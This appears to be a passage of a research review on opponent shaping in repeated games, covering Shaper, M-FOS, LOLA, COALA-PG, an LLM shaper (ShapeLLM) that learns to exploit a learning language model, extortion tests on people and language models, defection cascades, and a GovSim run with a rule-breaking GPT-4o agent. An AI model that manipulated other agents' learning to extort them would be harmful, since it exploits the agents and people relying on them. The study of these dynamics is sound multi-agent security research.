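Shaper trains in trials, each made up of many episodes of the game. The partner updates its policy after every episode, while Shaper keeps its weights fixed until the trial ends and then changes them to raise its total reward over the whole trial. It can therefore accept a low reward in an early episode if what the partner learns raises Shaper's reward in later ones. Shaper doesn't need the partner's weights or the derivatives in LOLA's formula, because it learns from the rewards it receives during the trial.

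To do this, Shaper needs two kinds of memory. It uses memory of the current episode to reward or punish particular moves, as tit-for-tat does, and memory of earlier episodes to follow how the partner's policy is changing. A single network holds both by keeping its memory when a new episode begins. The partner usually learns from many games at once, so Shaper also averages its memories across those games.

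The table gives rewards per episode against a naive learner in two games, averaged over 100 runs. The second game is a two-player version of Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma with tokens. M-FOS is an earlier method that uses separate networks for playing and for shaping. Good Shepherd is another earlier method, and its agent keeps no memory of past episodes.

| Method | Coins: shaper | Coins: learner | Token dilemma: shaper | Token dilemma: learner |
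|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two naive learners | 0.47 | 0.26 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 16.16 | 24.35 |

In the token dilemma, Shaper and its partner each earned about four times as much as two naive learners, and they shared the reward almost equally. With the other two methods, the shaper earned less than the learner. All three methods led a selfish learner to cooperate, but none substantially extorted it. An agent that learns to influence its partner for its own benefit can leave the partner better off, even without being rewarded for that.

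In Coins, Shaper exploited the learner, which would have done better with another naive learner. But Khan and colleagues consider the game inadequate for testing shaping because simple strategies work in it. Their table supports this view, since Good Shepherd earned the most in Coins despite having the least memory. The learner's loss is therefore weak evidence that the winning agent was tracking how its partner learned.

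Matching pennies is a better test of memory. Each player chooses heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A partner that keeps learning will find the best reply to any predictable policy, so a shaper has to change its play as the partner learns. In a grid version of this game, Good Shepherd earned 0.00 per episode, and Shaper earned 0.14 by exploiting its partner.

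The training method also mattered. Khan and colleagues used evolution strategies, which try many random variations of a network's weights and move towards the ones that score well. When they trained M-FOS by ordinary reinforcement learning instead, it earned only 7.42 in the token dilemma, not far above the 5.56 that two naive learners earned.

### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the same approach to language models and called it ShapeLLM. Their shaper and learner both started as gemma-2-2b-it, a small open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, except that defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5.

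A trial consisted of 5 episodes of 20 rounds, with 5 games running in parallel. The learner saw the rules and the last round's moves, and it updated its weights after each episode to increase its own reward. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred during the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". This gave it a rough record of how the learner's behaviour was changing. The shaper updated its weights only at the end of the trial. Both models answered with a single letter and couldn't talk to each other.

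After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table shows average payoffs per round over five training runs for pairs with a shaper, and over five or ten for pairs of naive learners. In Chicken, two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight, and both do badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, two hunters get the best result if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Learner with the shaper |
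|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned close to the highest possible payoff and the learner close to the lowest. These scores imply that in at least 96% of rounds, the shaper defected and the learner cooperated. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply. It then held its cooperation steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, before slowly reducing it almost to zero.

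This is worse than extortion, which has to leave the partner with at least 1 point a round because the partner can always get that much by defecting. With these payoffs, an extortioner can therefore earn at most 3.67. The shaper earned more only because the learner had stopped acting in its own interest. The learner could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting.

Garcia Segura and colleagues describe the shaper as guiding opponents towards "exploitable equilibria". That fits Chicken, where swerving is the best reply to a driver that always goes straight, but it doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma. The exploitation there may instead come from the same fading learning signal that weakens retaliation among cooperators. A learner that almost always cooperates rarely finds out what defection would earn, so it may keep cooperating long after the shaper has stopped making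 cooperation worthwhile. One could test this by freezing the finished shaper and letting the learner keep training, with enough random exploration to try defecting. If the learner recovered, its losses would depend on the shaper continuing to adapt. Garcia Segura and colleagues report no such trial, so it is unclear how long the exploitation would last.

The researchers tested whether the learner's starting behaviour mattered. A model's willingness to cooperate varied with the letters that stood for the two actions, so they chose letters that made the learner initially cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The learner ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points a round respectively. More cooperative learners did slightly worse, although the differences are within the margin of error. The shaper cut its cooperation faster against the more cooperative learners and had to encourage those inclined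 to defect for longer, so a learner's initial reluctance to cooperate delayed the exploitation but barely reduced it.

Several checks suggest that the effect comes from learning to shape. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the current episode's outcomes, both still ended at 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone did not produce it. Presenting the payoffs as a table weakened the effect, but the shaper still earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53, below the mutual-defection payoff. Reversing the order of the actions made both models start by cooperating 99% of the time, and in some runs neither changed. Once the researchers rewarded early exploration, the shaper again exploited the learner, earning 3.99 to the learner's 0.02.

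The prosocial experiments used the same method with different incentives. In the stag hunt, two naive learners usually ended up hunting hare, but with a shaper, both players hunted stag in every run. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's at 3. The shaper then had no reason to exploit the learner, and it increased the learner's payoff from 1.00 to 2.86. A developer could therefore use a shaper to teach selfish agents to cooperate, provided the shaper gains most from mutual cooperation.

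Rewarding the shaper for both players' payoffs is not enough to produce mutual cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding it with the sum of the two payoffs, the equilibrium became one in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. Under these payoffs, the shaper raises the sum by cooperating whatever the learner does, so the learner can defect without retaliation.

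The victims in these experiments were easy targets. They were naive learners, without the training to reciprocate that Advantage Alignment provides. They updated their weights on games played against the shaper and could see only one round back. Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the learner's training settings nearly constant but adjusted the shaper's learning rate and other settings for each game and opponent, so the results describe an attacker tuned to its target. They also tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation. They leave open the possibilities that larger models would shape more effectively or resist shaping better.

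This method also requires the model to learn from its games with the shaper. A shaper could therefore use it on language models that keep training on their interactions with other agents, but not on a model with frozen weights, although such a model can still adapt to the record of the game in its prompt.

### Fixed extortioners against people and language models

Humans also adapt during a game, and they don't simply give in to extortion. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing what it was. The program was either extortionate or generous. A generous zero-determinant strategy enforces

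(3 − own payoff) = χ × (3 − partner's payoff),

so it takes the larger share of any loss when cooperation fails. Full cooperation earns a person the most against either program, but the payoffs are equal only with the generous one.

People cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds against both the strongly generous program and the strongly extortionate one. In the last three, they cooperated in 85.4% of rounds with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. The difference was smaller with milder programs and disappeared when participants knew beforehand that they were playing a computer. McAvoy and colleagues conclude that people gave up some of their own payoff to protect fairness.

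They also simulated two kinds of learner. The selfish learner, which keeps any change that raises its own payoff, learned to cooperate with both programs. The other learner narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs when the gap is large, and otherwise raises their total. Like the people, it failed to cooperate fully with the extortioner. The only way to equalise payoffs with an extortioner is to bring both down to 1, so narrowing the gap protects this learner from extortion by making cooperation break down.

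*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open language models against the same four programs. Two are extortionate and two are generous, with a strong version (χ = 3) and a mild version (χ = 1.5) of each type. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, and the prompt gave the number of rounds in advance. The extortionate programs open with defection and never cooperate after their partner has defected, so a model has to cooperate first to get any cooperation from them.

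A model that always cooperated with the strong extortioner would earn about 55 points over the game, and the extortioner would earn about 113. If the model always defected, both would earn 30. Resisting extortion would therefore lower the model's score by about 25 points and the extortioner's by about 83.

The first column of figures below shows how much more often each model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones, in percentage points. The second shows how much less often it cooperated after the program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

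| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +53 | +93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +33 | +47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +2 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +7 | +14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −28 |

Against the extortioners, cooperation mostly broke down for the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their games clustered near mutual defection, at about 1 point a round for each side. The instruction-tuned models' scores varied more, and they were exploited more, with the extortioner finishing ahead more often. Llama cooperated more often after an extortioner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. The two types of model don't divide cleanly, though, because Olmo hardly distinguished between the programs.

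Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models' behaviour "passive compliance", but their main measure can't establish that by itself. Full cooperation earns the most against both kinds of program, apart from the last round, so a model that maximised its own points would also show almost no difference between them. A large difference suggests that a model resists unfair terms, but not necessarily that it plays well. The second measure is more informative about Llama, since a model that cooperates more after its partner defects invites further defection.

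Some of the reasoning models' resistance to extortion also came from ignoring how the partner would respond, rather than from principle. In one of Qwen's reasoning traces, the model assumed that its partner would cooperate with a fixed probability p, compared 3p points for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, and concluded that it should defect. Treating p as fixed is the naive learner's assumption, applied here within a single game. It would lead a model to defect on a generous partner too.

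The researchers therefore added a reminder that maximising the payoff in a single round might not give the highest total score. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous programs and its cooperation with extortioners then rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. Qwen cooperated more steadily with the generous programs, while its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed quickly. Llama's behaviour barely changed. If Qwen had followed the reminder literally, it would have cooperated with the extortioners too, since that raises its own total. Its behaviour looked more like that of the human players, who accepted a lower score rather than let the other side take most of the gain.

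These programs never change their strategy, so they can only keep offering bad terms and wait for the partner to accept them. A shaper that learns could abandon extortion when its partner resists. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that extortion turns into cooperation when two learning-aware agents play each other.

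## Shapers against agents that reciprocate or shape back

A shaper cannot change a frozen tit-for-tat player, and in the prisoner's dilemma its lead over that player can never exceed the largest payoff difference in a single round. An agent that reciprocates now but keeps learning is less safe, because a shaper can teach it to stop reciprocating. Freezing an agent's weights doesn't guarantee safety if the agent still adapts its play during a game. The most promising protection for agents that keep learning or adapting is to shape the shaper in return, but this works only under some conditions.

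### Reciprocators that keep updating their weights

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament between four learning methods. Each pair played 100 episodes, and both players could change their policies after each one. Each player got −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3.

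The four methods were naive learning, LOLA, M-MAML and M-FOS, the researchers' own shaper. M-MAML searches in advance for a good opening policy and then learns naively from it. The opening policies it found were generally close to tit-for-tat. M-FOS takes both players' current policies as input before each episode and sets its own next policy directly. It is trained to maximise its reward over the whole series of episodes.

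| Partner | M-FOS | Partner against M-FOS | Partner against its own copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 | −1.17 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA agents usually learn tit-for-tat when they play each other, and here they averaged −1.09. Against M-FOS they averaged −2.09, slightly less than they would have earned by always defecting.

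M-MAML's result shows most clearly that the danger comes from continuing to learn. A tit-for-tat player that never updated its policy could fall at most 3 points behind in this game, however many rounds it lasted. M-MAML started with an approximation of tit-for-tat and fell behind by an average of 1.19 points a round. The approximation could explain some of that loss, but most of a loss that large must have come from M-MAML's later updates.

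Since a learner becomes more forgiving with a reciprocating partner, a shaper can reciprocate until the learner rarely retaliates and then defect on it. Lu and colleagues observed a similar sequence against the naive learner, in which M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The learner kept adjusting, but it could never reach its best reply in the one update it had before M-FOS changed policy again.

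The researchers tested how much of the exploitation depended on these small steps by building a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate the best reply. M-FOS then settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71. With these payoffs, its partner could have averaged at most −1.58, so M-FOS gained at least three times as much over mutual defection as its partner did. An agent that learns faster therefore avoids doing worse than mutual defection, but it can still be extorted.

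LOLA is vulnerable for a different reason. It assumes its opponent is a naive learner, but M-FOS plans over all 100 updates. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* calls this assumption a shortcoming.

The evidence that M-FOS can exploit LOLA is weaker than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each pairing. The version trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, scored the −0.73 against LOLA. The version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is almost exactly mutual cooperation. Both versions exploited M-MAML. We can therefore be more confident that a shaper can exploit a near-reciprocator that learns naively than that it can exploit one that shapes.

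M-FOS also had unusual access to its partner's exact probabilities of cooperating. In Coins, where it could observe only how its partner played, it still scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner's −24.62, though simple strategies can also win that game.

### When two extortioners meet

The two M-FOS agents that averaged −1.01 had learned policies close to tit-for-tat. They began training mostly against naive learners, which the researchers gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. It is not obvious why practice in exploiting learners should lead to cooperation.

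In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google explain this by separating the two stages. They used prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and policies that depend only on the last round. A learning-aware agent trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when it started out always defecting. They fitted Press and Dyson's formula to 64 of these trained policies, and it matched them well and random policies much worse.

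When two extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The extortioner from the previous section, which takes three times its partner's gain, gets the mutual-defection payoff of 1 when it plays a copy of itself. Either copy could raise its payoff to 1.91 by always cooperating, because the other's policy rewards cooperation. Both have this incentive, so each extortioner's attempt to make its partner cooperate also moves the partner away from extortion.

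LOLA gets a similar result less directly. It simulates its partner taking naive learning steps, starting from the partner's real policy. After only a few steps, the simulated partner is still close to the real one, which is also a LOLA agent trying to shape. LOLA therefore partly accounts for facing another extortioner.

When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look 20 steps ahead, the simulated partner drifted too far from the real one, and two LOLA agents earned little from each other. The agents had learned to extort, not simply to defect. When the researchers froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner. The two agents did badly together because each tried to extort the other without accounting for the other's attempt. Adding the ordinary gradient, which treats the partner's current policy as fixed, improved their results, and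 at 20 steps it needed more than half the weight.

LOLA's short horizon helps it cooperate with other LOLA agents, but it may also let a shaper that looks further ahead exploit it.

Mutual extortion can also end very badly in other games. Lu and colleagues tested Chicken, with payoffs of 0 each if both drivers swerve and −100 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. LOLA learned to go straight after about one update, which worked against most learners. But two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, so they must have crashed in about 86% of rounds. When extortion fails in Chicken, both agents crash and get the worst payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, they do no worse than under mutual defection, and both can still gain by becoming more cooperative.

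Chicken also rewards whichever side commits first. M-FOS normally had to start from a random policy, and LOLA then extorted it, scoring 0.87 to M-FOS's −0.94. When the researchers let M-FOS choose its opening policy, M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

### Why shapers need naive learners to practise on

A designer who trains extortioners first and pairs them later has to plan the stages. Meulemans and colleagues found that training in a mixed pool makes this unnecessary. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another when they also trained against naive learners, but kept defecting when they trained only with one another.

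If a shaper always defects, a naive learner has no reason to cooperate with it. The shaper does better by sometimes cooperating after the learner has cooperated, which gives the learner a reason to cooperate more often. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium in a pool with naive learners. Agents that started out almost always defecting first became more likely to cooperate after a partner had cooperated. They became more willing to open with cooperation later, under pressure from the other learning-aware agents.

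Without naive learners, this first step never happens. All the agents update slowly and at the same time, so none of them sees a partner learn from its behaviour during a trial. Their training contains no information about how defection affects a partner's later policy, so they are in the same position as naive learners.

Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either. Agents that started with it moved to slightly different policies, because naive learners learned to cooperate faster against those policies. The agents that started with tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with one another.

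The naive learners did much less well, because the learning-aware agents kept extorting them while cooperating among themselves. "Cooperation in a mixed pool" therefore describes how the shapers treat one another, and that cooperation depends on their continuing to train against agents that can't shape back.

These results used exact calculations of each policy's payoff. To test the idea with agents that learn from experience, Meulemans and colleagues had to solve a problem of scale. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of B games at once, so one move in one game changes the update by only about 1/B, but the updated policy then affects all B games. Their training rule, COALA-PG, credits each move with

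(1/B) × (rewards still to come in this game's current episode) + (1/B) × (rewards from all later episodes, summed over the B games),

and adds up the effects of all the moves in the batch, so that many tiny influences on the learner remain visible.

The M-FOS rule leaves out the first 1/B. With 16 games in a batch, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, this would give the current episode 16 times too much weight, which favours defecting now over shaping the learner for later. The researchers trained the same recurrent network under each rule in a pool where 75% of opponents were naive. Each trial lasted 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and the agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. With COALA-PG, the agents cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners, keeping them cooperative early in the trial and exploiting them near the end. With the M-FOS rule, the whole group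 defected. M-FOS's earlier success had relied on exact payoffs and much simpler policies, so a shaper's success depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

The researchers also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a small grid. A new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 per step. With P patches of dirt, an apple appears in the orchard with probability

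1 − min(1, P/3),

so one patch cuts the chance to two thirds, and three stop growth altogether. A player can also "zap" the other at close range, which usually freezes it for five steps.

Against naive learners, the shaper earned more than agents trained with the other rules, which were less capable shapers. Its partners zapped less often and cleaned considerably more than it did. The river stayed cleaner, more apples grew, and despite their extra cleaning, the naive learners also earned more than they did against the other agents. This doesn't show how they would have done with a partner that shared the cleaning fairly.

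COALA-PG agents trained in a pool of naive and learning-aware partners split the cleaning more evenly with one another and zapped even less. Together they earned more than agents trained under the other rules. These shapers left more of the cleaning to naive partners, which couldn't influence their training, than to learning-aware partners, which could.

### Agents that adapt within a game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Marissa Weis and colleagues, including Meulemans, asked whether remembering earlier moves is enough to make an agent with frozen weights vulnerable to a shaper. They used the same payoffs and games of 100 rounds.

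They first trained an agent against partners with fixed, randomly generated policies that depended only on the last round. The agent got no information about which partner it faced, but it learned to work this out from the partner's moves. Within a single game, it found something close to the best reply to each partner they tested it on.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. This worked because the frozen agent was good at finding best replies, and the best reply to a steady extortioner is to cooperate.

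They repeated the experiment with two training methods. One, called predictive policy improvement, learns to predict the course of the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move. With this method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly below the 1 point from mutual cooperation. With the other, a standard reinforcement learning method called A2C, the attacker earned about 1.25, which means the frozen agent earned at most 0.5. The A2C attacker played irregularly, and the researchers suggest that it had found a more complicated weakness than the one ordinary extortion exploits.

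In the third stage, two agents that had learned to extort played each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and further training strengthened the change. Agents trained with predictive policy improvement moved towards cooperation. Those trained with A2C cooperated at first, but with some random seeds they fell back into mutual defection. Mutual extortion may therefore lead agents to start cooperating without ensuring that they continue.

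These stages can arise without a designer arranging each one. Weis and colleagues used two training methods, and under both, agents played half their games against one another and half against random fixed policies. The agents converged on cooperation with both methods. Partway through training, they tried to extort each other early in a game and became more cooperative later in it. They mostly defected against fixed partners that did not reciprocate.

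Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection. One removed the fixed partners, so agents had no reason to learn to adapt during a game. The other kept the fixed partners but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. An agent with that information doesn't need to learn about its partner from how it behaves, so the partner has much less chance to influence it by behaving differently. The second change left the variety of partners the same, which shows that variety helped only when it forced agents to adapt during the game.

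Adaptability therefore both allows extortion and is a necessary step towards cooperation. The outcome depends on whether the extortioner's partner is still training. In the second stage, the frozen agent could respond within each game, but it couldn't learn from thousands of games that its responses were rewarding extortion. In the third stage, both agents could learn this.

Weis and colleagues don't report freezing one of their final cooperative agents and training a new attacker against it. A steady extortioner might succeed against such an agent, because the agent still looks for the best reply to fixed partners. The experiments also used small networks in a game with two actions. The researchers expect the approach to extend to large language models, which already adapt to what is in their prompts, but they tested none. The reasoning models in *SODE* mostly refused an extortioner's terms,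 so adapting to a partner doesn't always mean looking for the best reply.

### Lasting exploitation between identical learners

Exploitation can also arise and persist when neither agent tries to shape the other. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) studied two naive learners with the same learning rule and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Like Wolfe and Plotkin's learners, these adjust only how often they return cooperation and how often they forgive defection.

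Depending on where they started, the players ended in mutual cooperation, in mutual defection, or in a stable state where one exploited the other. Their equations allow a whole range of such unequal states. Here is one, with the payoffs each player would get by changing its policy alone:

| | Exploiter | Exploited player |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperates after cooperation | 53% | 98% |
| Cooperates after defection | 10% | 51% |
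| Cooperates overall | 40% | 70% |
| Payoff per round | 3.12 | 1.62 |
| Payoff if it always defected | 3.04 | 1.41 |
| Payoff if it always cooperated | 2.95 | 1.58 |

The exploited player's strategy is close to generous tit-for-tat. It would earn less by defecting more, because the exploiter punishes defection, and it would also earn less by cooperating more. The exploiter would likewise lose by changing in either direction, and it earns slightly more than the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation. After a small disturbance, the two players would settle into a similar unequal state.

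These states are stable only if

T − R − P + S > 0.

This means that defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) than against a defector (P − S). The exploiter's partner cooperates more often than the exploiter does, so the exploiter has more reason to defect than its partner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference between these gains, (T − R) − (P − S), is 1. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 4.5, the difference became negative, and the players always ended in full cooperation or full defection.

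Small differences in the players' initial strategies could decide which one exploited the other. In one set of runs, with R = 3.25, player 1 began by cooperating 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% of the time after defection. Player 2 also began by cooperating 90% of the time after cooperation, but the researchers varied how often it initially cooperated after defection.

| Defections player 2 initially forgives | Outcome |
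|---:|---|
| 10% | Mutual cooperation |
| 25% | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 65% | Mutual cooperation |
| 70% | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

In the second case, both players at first moved towards cooperation, but player 2 became so forgiving that it kept cooperating even when player 1 began to defect more. In the last case, player 2 punished player 1 so hard for exploiting it that player 1 became the more cooperative of the two. An unequal outcome is therefore poor evidence that the winner is a more sophisticated learner.

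The condition also raises a doubt about the results on mutual extortion. T − R − P + S is zero for the payoffs in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, Weis and colleagues' experiments, and Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Fujimoto and Kaneko's learners can't sustain exploitation under such payoffs. The condition may not carry over to the learning-aware agents, because their policies are more complex. Still, we shouldn't assume that their extortion would turn into cooperation as readily under the usual payoffs.

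The exploited player in the first table could escape by looking further ahead. If it switched to tit-for-tat, its payoff would first fall from 1.62 to 1.50, and the exploiter's would fall from 3.12 to 1.50. The exploiter could then raise its own payoff to as much as 3 by cooperating more. A shaper could accept the initial loss, which a naive learner never does.

### Shaping as a route to cooperation or a threat

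The same experiments can be read as hopeful or worrying. Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues present shaping as a way for selfish agents to cooperate without a central authority or shared rewards. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of security problems among interacting AI systems, uses M-FOS as a case study and emphasises that it steers its opponents over long periods without access to their learning rules. Lu and colleagues themselves suggest that M-FOS could shape trading models, recommendation systems and anything else that trains on real-world data.

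Both readings begin with a shaper extorting a learner, but they differ in whether the learner can shape back. If it can't, the shaper has no reason to offer better terms, and the extortion continues. If it can, each side's pressure on the other can lead both to cooperate. The results against LOLA suggest that the two sides also need to plan roughly equally far ahead, since LOLA shapes its partners but one version of M-FOS still exploited it. The crashes in Chicken show that the ability to shape back doesn't guarantee cooperation.

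An agent may not need to keep learning to shape back. The Advantage Alignment agent and Weis and colleagues' agent both had frozen weights, but the attacker trained against the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead of extorting it. That agent had learned to retaliate, so its attacker could do no better than cooperate. Weis and colleagues' agent instead looked for the best reply to whatever it faced, which let its attacker gain from extortion.

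## How one defector can set off a cascade

In a pair, a reciprocator's withdrawal affects only the defector, but in a group the remaining contributors also see one fewer contributor, and some may withdraw in response. In a defection cascade, one agent's defection leads conditional cooperators to withdraw, and their withdrawal leads others to do the same. This can leave a group with no cooperators even though only one member started out free-riding.

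### A threshold example

In the five-player project from earlier, each contribution takes 1 point from the contributor and returns 0.6 to every player. In this example, one player never contributes, and the other four, A, B, C and D, all contribute in round 1. After that, each of the four contributes only if enough other players did in the previous round. A needs four, B three, C two and D one.

| Round | A (needs 4) | B (needs 3) | C (needs 2) | D (needs 1) | Defector earns |
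|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2.4 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | 1.8 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | 1.2 |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | 0.6 |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | 0 |

Only A stops contributing in response to the defector alone. B would have tolerated one free-rider, but once A stops, there are two. C and D stop a round or two later, when the number of free-riders exceeds what they will tolerate. Over the five rounds, the defector earns 6 points, A earns 5, B 4, C 3 and D 2, so the most tolerant member earns the least.

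Now suppose A needs three other contributors instead of four. Each of the four contributors sees three others contributing in round 1, so all four keep contributing in every round. Over five rounds, each contributor earns 7 points and the defector earns 12. The two groups differ only in A's tolerance for one free-rider, but cooperation breaks down in the first while the defector keeps exploiting the second. The defector would much prefer the second group. Models that withdraw quickly from unfair partners, as the reasoning models in *SODE* did, would probably act like A in the first group.

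A cascade can also stop partway. It ends as soon as each of the m remaining contributors needs at most m − 1 others to contribute. If the thresholds are 4, 3, 1 and 1, A and B stop contributing, but C and D each need only one other contributor, so they continue and earn 0.2 points a round.

Adding a member that always contributes helps only if it fills the right place. In the original group, with thresholds of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the outcome depends on whom the steady cooperator replaces:

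| Steady cooperator replaces | Players still contributing at the end |
|---|---:|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 1 (the steady cooperator alone) |

Replacing A with a steady cooperator removes the first link in the cascade. Replacing D instead removes only the last link, and the steady cooperator then loses 0.4 points a round supporting four free-riders.

If the fifth player were a cooperator instead of a defector, the first two groups would both cooperate fully, and an observer could not tell which group's cooperation a defector would destroy.

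Removing the defector after a collapse doesn't restore cooperation, because every remaining player is waiting for somebody else to contribute. But if a steady cooperator takes the defector's place, D starts contributing again after one round, followed by C, B and A, reversing the cascade.

Real agents are unlikely to have such sharp thresholds. The closest evidence that language models behave similarly concerns beliefs. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents adopted their peers' claims along an S-shaped curve, which is a softened threshold, and preventing a belief was easier than dislodging it once established. This result may not carry over to contributing, because an agent that contributes gives something up, which is usually not true of believing a claim.

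### Cascades within an episode and through retraining

In the threshold example, the cascade happens within an episode, as agents with fixed policies react to one another. If a steady cooperator replaces the defector in a new episode, all five start by contributing and cooperation returns.

A cascade through retraining is slower and lasts longer. A defector makes cooperation less rewarding, so the other agents learn to cooperate less, which further reduces the reward for those that still cooperate. The agents keep their new policies in later episodes, including games with partners that never played against the defector.

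A group can survive the first kind of cascade and still be vulnerable to the second. Suppose five reciprocators take part in the same project, and each becomes 12.5 percentage points less likely to contribute for each of the others that didn't contribute in the last round. A player loses a net 0.4 points by contributing, so it benefits only if its contribution leads the others to contribute more later.

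One contribution by a learner raises the four others' contributions by 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 in the next round. The others then respond to one another's increases, which brings the total increase to 0.8. The learner receives 0.6 points per contribution, so it gains 0.48 points from this increase. This is slightly more than the 0.4 points it loses by contributing, so it has reason to keep contributing.

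If a permanent defector replaces one of the five, the other four settle at contributing in 80% of rounds, so cooperation doesn't collapse within the episode. But each learner now has only three responsive partners, so a contribution brings in 0.5 further contributions, worth 0.30 points. That is less than the 0.4 points the contributor loses directly, so every learner gains by contributing less. If one learns to stop contributing, the return for the other three falls to about 0.17 points. Further training would therefore undo the cooperation that was preserved while the policies were fixed.

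Agents' cooperation depends on their partners during training. Eccles and colleagues found that copies of a prosocial innovator turned selfish when they trained without imitators. None of the language-model experiments discussed here put a defector among reciprocators and then retrained them.

The closest substitute is an experiment in which agents copy successful strategies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had language models write selfish and collective strategies for a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a game of collective risk. As the selfish share of a group grew, welfare collapsed with every model, though at different speeds. When strategies could spread by cultural evolution, groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the games. The outcome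 resembles a retraining cascade, but copying also spreads selfishness when no cooperator withdraws in response to a defector, because free-riders outscore the cooperators in their group.

### Greedy agents in a shared-resource game

To observe a cascade within an episode, an experimenter needs round-by-round data on each agent, in which agents stop cooperating one after another. The experimenter also needs a comparison group without the defector, because cooperation often declines anyway. No experiment below reports a full chain of withdrawals. Most report only averages, which can fall just because the defector itself does so much damage.

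In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues ran an early test in a simulation called GovSim. Its agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but die out if the stock falls below 5 tons. Five agents can therefore catch 10 tons each a month indefinitely. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

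The researchers let four GPT-4o agents run each resource for three months and then added a fifth. They instructed it to make money, to break rules if necessary and not to care whether any fish were left. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 12 months.

| Resource | Runs that survived, ordinary group | Runs that survived, greedy newcomer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
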